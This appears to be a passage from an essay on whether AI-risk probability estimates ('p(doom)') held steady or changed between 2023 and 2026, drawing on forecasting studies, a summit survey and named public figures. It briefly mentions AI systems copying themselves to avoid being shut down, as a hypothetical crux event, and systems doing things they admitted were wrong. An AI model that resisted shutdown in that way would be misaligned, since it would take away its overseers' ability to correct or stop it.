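The exact numbers were much less stable than the disagreement. Not counting the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates within eight weeks. One worried participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another gave a similar reason for going from 25% to 20%, and a third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation. In an interview, this third participant could have said "about 20%" both times, which would have hidden the change.

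The study is good evidence that worried people tend to stay worried, but rather poor evidence that they keep the same probability. If two months of news and discussion could halve one estimate and change most of the others, we should expect many public figures' estimates to have moved between 2023 and 2026.

There are still some reasons to doubt even that the disagreement persisted. Participants joined as members of one camp or the other and recorded their estimates at the start, so they may have felt committed to them. Aliases hid their identities from readers, but not from the opponents and moderators they met on video calls. Both groups also said that they would learn a lot about the risk if their peers changed their minds by 2030. This is reasonable if they trust their peers' judgement, but it means that a camp can keep its view partly because each member is waiting for the others to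 change theirs. The tournament's organisers offered prizes, but they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

Neither study covers the years that matter most here. The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the collaboration ended in May 2023.

Since then, participants in the 2022 tournament have had a good reason to reconsider. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had thought this only 2.3% likely, and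 experts 8.6%. A superforecaster whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress ought to have raised it after that, but one who thought that even very capable AI would be safe had no need to.

The Institute's follow-up found no link between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. But it compared the new results with risk estimates from 2022, so it doesn't show what the participants believe now. Asking the same 169 people the same questions again, without showing them their old answers, would be one of the best tests of whether their beliefs changed.

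### Did worried people still say 25% in 2026?

A survey from February 2026 might seem to extend these results to the present. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the average 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

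The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration also started with a median estimate of 25% in April 2023. Someone could compare the two figures and conclude that experts' concern had not changed in three years.

The survey results don't show whether beliefs changed, because different groups of people answered questions about different events. The February question counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. Some respondents said the difference mattered to them, including one who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. If all 59 had answered the narrower question from 2023, their median could have been well below 25%, and the results might have suggested that experts had become less worried.

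The guest list is a bigger problem because, as with Lovely's interviews, the organisers were unlikely to invite anyone who had stopped worrying since 2023. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how many such people there are. Some attendees had also read essays about the main risks before they answered, and one critic complained that the organisers had favoured people who already shared a particular set of views.

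The published results include no earlier answers to the question from the same people. If the organisers kept a private list linking names to answers, they could ask all 59 again in 2029, including anyone who had left the field by then. That would be much better evidence of whether beliefs changed than asking whoever attended a summit that year.

### How often do people revise in public?

Public revisions show that people can change their p(doom), and very roughly how often they do. Three of the people discussed earlier have given figures on more than one date, and their records look quite different from one another.

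Hendrycks's estimate rose from about 20% to more than 80% in roughly two years. That multiplies the odds by at least 16, too large a change for rounding or loose speaking to explain. Buterin's estimate went from "around 0.1" to 12%, which raises the odds by less than a quarter and may not reflect a change in his view.

Kokotajlo's p(doom) hardly moved between 2023 and 2025, but he also publishes dated forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. In January 2026 he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Readers can compare later forecasts with this one to see whether his expectations have changed. This is a better record than most public figures leave, but it covers only his views on timing, and someone could change all of their predicted arrival dates while keeping the same p(doom).

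We can't tell from these cases what share of people revise their estimates, because nobody has counted those who reconsidered and kept their number. A jump from 20% to 80% is newsworthy, but few people would report that someone had reconsidered and stayed at 20%. Small changes like Buterin's can also disappear from the record.

At least three of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table (Hendrycks, Buterin and Destiny) appear to have given new figures, judging by the table's notes and older copies. That is about 8% if the 39 names are taken as the total. The Institute's studies have proper totals and show much higher rates of change. Fifteen of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration changed their estimates in eight weeks, and about a quarter of the returning panellists moved by more than a level in nine months.

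The comparison isn't entirely fair to the public figures. Participants in the collaboration gave precise estimates, so a move from 21% to 18% counted as a change, and the panellists answered a question about impact. Still, informed people often give a different number when they answer a carefully worded question a second time. People rarely do so in interviews, most likely because interviews are bad at picking up changes in belief.

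### A p(doom) rebuilt from its parts

A blogger who had debated Shapira about AI risk published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025. About a year later, the blogger took the unusual step of redoing the whole calculation, and raised the estimate to 17.42%.

The calculation starts from eleven reasons why AI might not destroy humanity, which Shapira had collected. They include the ideas that human-level AI is a long way off, that intelligent systems will turn out to be moral, and that researchers will solve the alignment problem. Catastrophe happens only if every one of them fails, so the blogger multiplied the chances of failure:

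own estimate = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₁)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first reason saves us, p₂ is the probability that the second saves us if the first fails, and so on. The result was 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026.

The rise of nearly five points combines changes in both directions. The blogger had become surer that human-level AI was coming soon. They had also become less hopeful that intelligence brings good morals, because more capable systems still did things that the systems themselves admitted were wrong. But the blogger was more optimistic that humans could catch and stop a dangerous system in time, because the past year's accidents had arrived gradually and got people's attention. They reported that nothing in the past year had changed their view on several of the other reasons.

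The blogger then allowed for the possibility of being wrong. They gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median was 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and 40% to their own estimate:

final estimate = 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

In 2025 they had reduced their own estimate far more, because of the long history of failed doomsday predictions and because AI developers and government officials seemed calm. They now think both adjustments were mistakes.

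We can use this account to separate new evidence from a new method. The final figure rose from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42% in 2026. Putting the 2025 estimate of 37.5% into the 2026 formula gives 15.5%, so about 12 of the 14 points come from the new method and only about two from changed views on the eleven reasons. A reader who saw only the final figures might have assumed that the outlook for AI safety had become much worse.

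The blogger's figure went up, but the same record would be just as useful if the figure had stayed at 3.38%. Readers could still have seen whether the parts of the estimate had stayed the same or had changed and cancelled out, and what the blogger thought of the year's main events. "Nothing I have seen has changed my view" is stronger evidence when it is about one particular reason than when it is about AI risk in general, because the writer is more likely to have thought about that reason.

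The exercise has weaknesses too. The blogger admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight they say they gave superforecasters the year before, the final figure would be 9.1%, so the two decimal places mean very little. The superforecasters' 0.88% was for the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, which is a different event from doom. The blogger also had the old article at hand, so seeing the old probabilities may have kept them from changing some of the new ones. They could have avoided this by writing down all eleven new probabilities before looking at the old ones.

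### When would the same number mean the same belief?

A repeated estimate is good evidence that beliefs stayed the same only if people whose beliefs have changed are unlikely to repeat it (a high likelihood ratio). Much of this depends on how the person asks. As with interviews, it helps to specify the event and the date, ask for the parts of the estimate first, and leave out the earlier figure. Asking for a precise estimate instead of a range also makes small changes easier to detect.

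A speaker's record of revising estimates is also evidence. Suppose two researchers both say 15% in 2023 and again in 2026. One has published an estimate every six months, starting with 15%, 18%, 22% and 17%, and given her reasons each time. The other has said 15% in every interview. The first has shown she is willing to report a new number, so when she repeats an old one, she has probably reconsidered it and found that it still fits. But a record of revising one forecast may not carry over to another. Hinton has publicly shortened his timelines several times while giving the same p(doom) range.

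A speaker can also say in advance what would change her mind. Participants in the adversarial collaboration did this by giving their p(doom) on the assumption that a particular event would happen by 2030. One of the most important events was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks a fairly informative event is 20% likely. She would go up to 3.37% if it happened and down to 0.41% if it didn't. The average of those two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is her current 1%.

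By her own account, that event should have moved this sceptic's estimate away from 1% by 2030, whichever way it turns out. If she still says 1% then, she might have learned something else that brought her back to it, and she could explain what it was. If she had no explanation, repeating the estimate would suggest that she hadn't reconsidered the question. Destiny made a similar but less specific promise when he said how he would react to a hacking event.

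People also reveal something about their beliefs through what they give up. Repeating an estimate of 15% is easy, but leaving a well-paid job or a successful career in mathematics is a large sacrifice. Such a decision is evidence of what the person believed when they made it, so Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 doesn't show what he thought in 2026. Coxon's resignation and Tsimerman's move into AI safety both came in 2026, so they are much better evidence of what each man believed that year. Staying in a job is harder to interpret, because someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years may find it easier to carry on than to leave, even if she has become less worried.

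Even when people give up a lot to act on their beliefs about AI risk, we can infer little about the exact probability they have in mind, because they might act the same way at a very different probability. For example, people would refuse to board Hinton's bus whether the risk was 10% or 40%.
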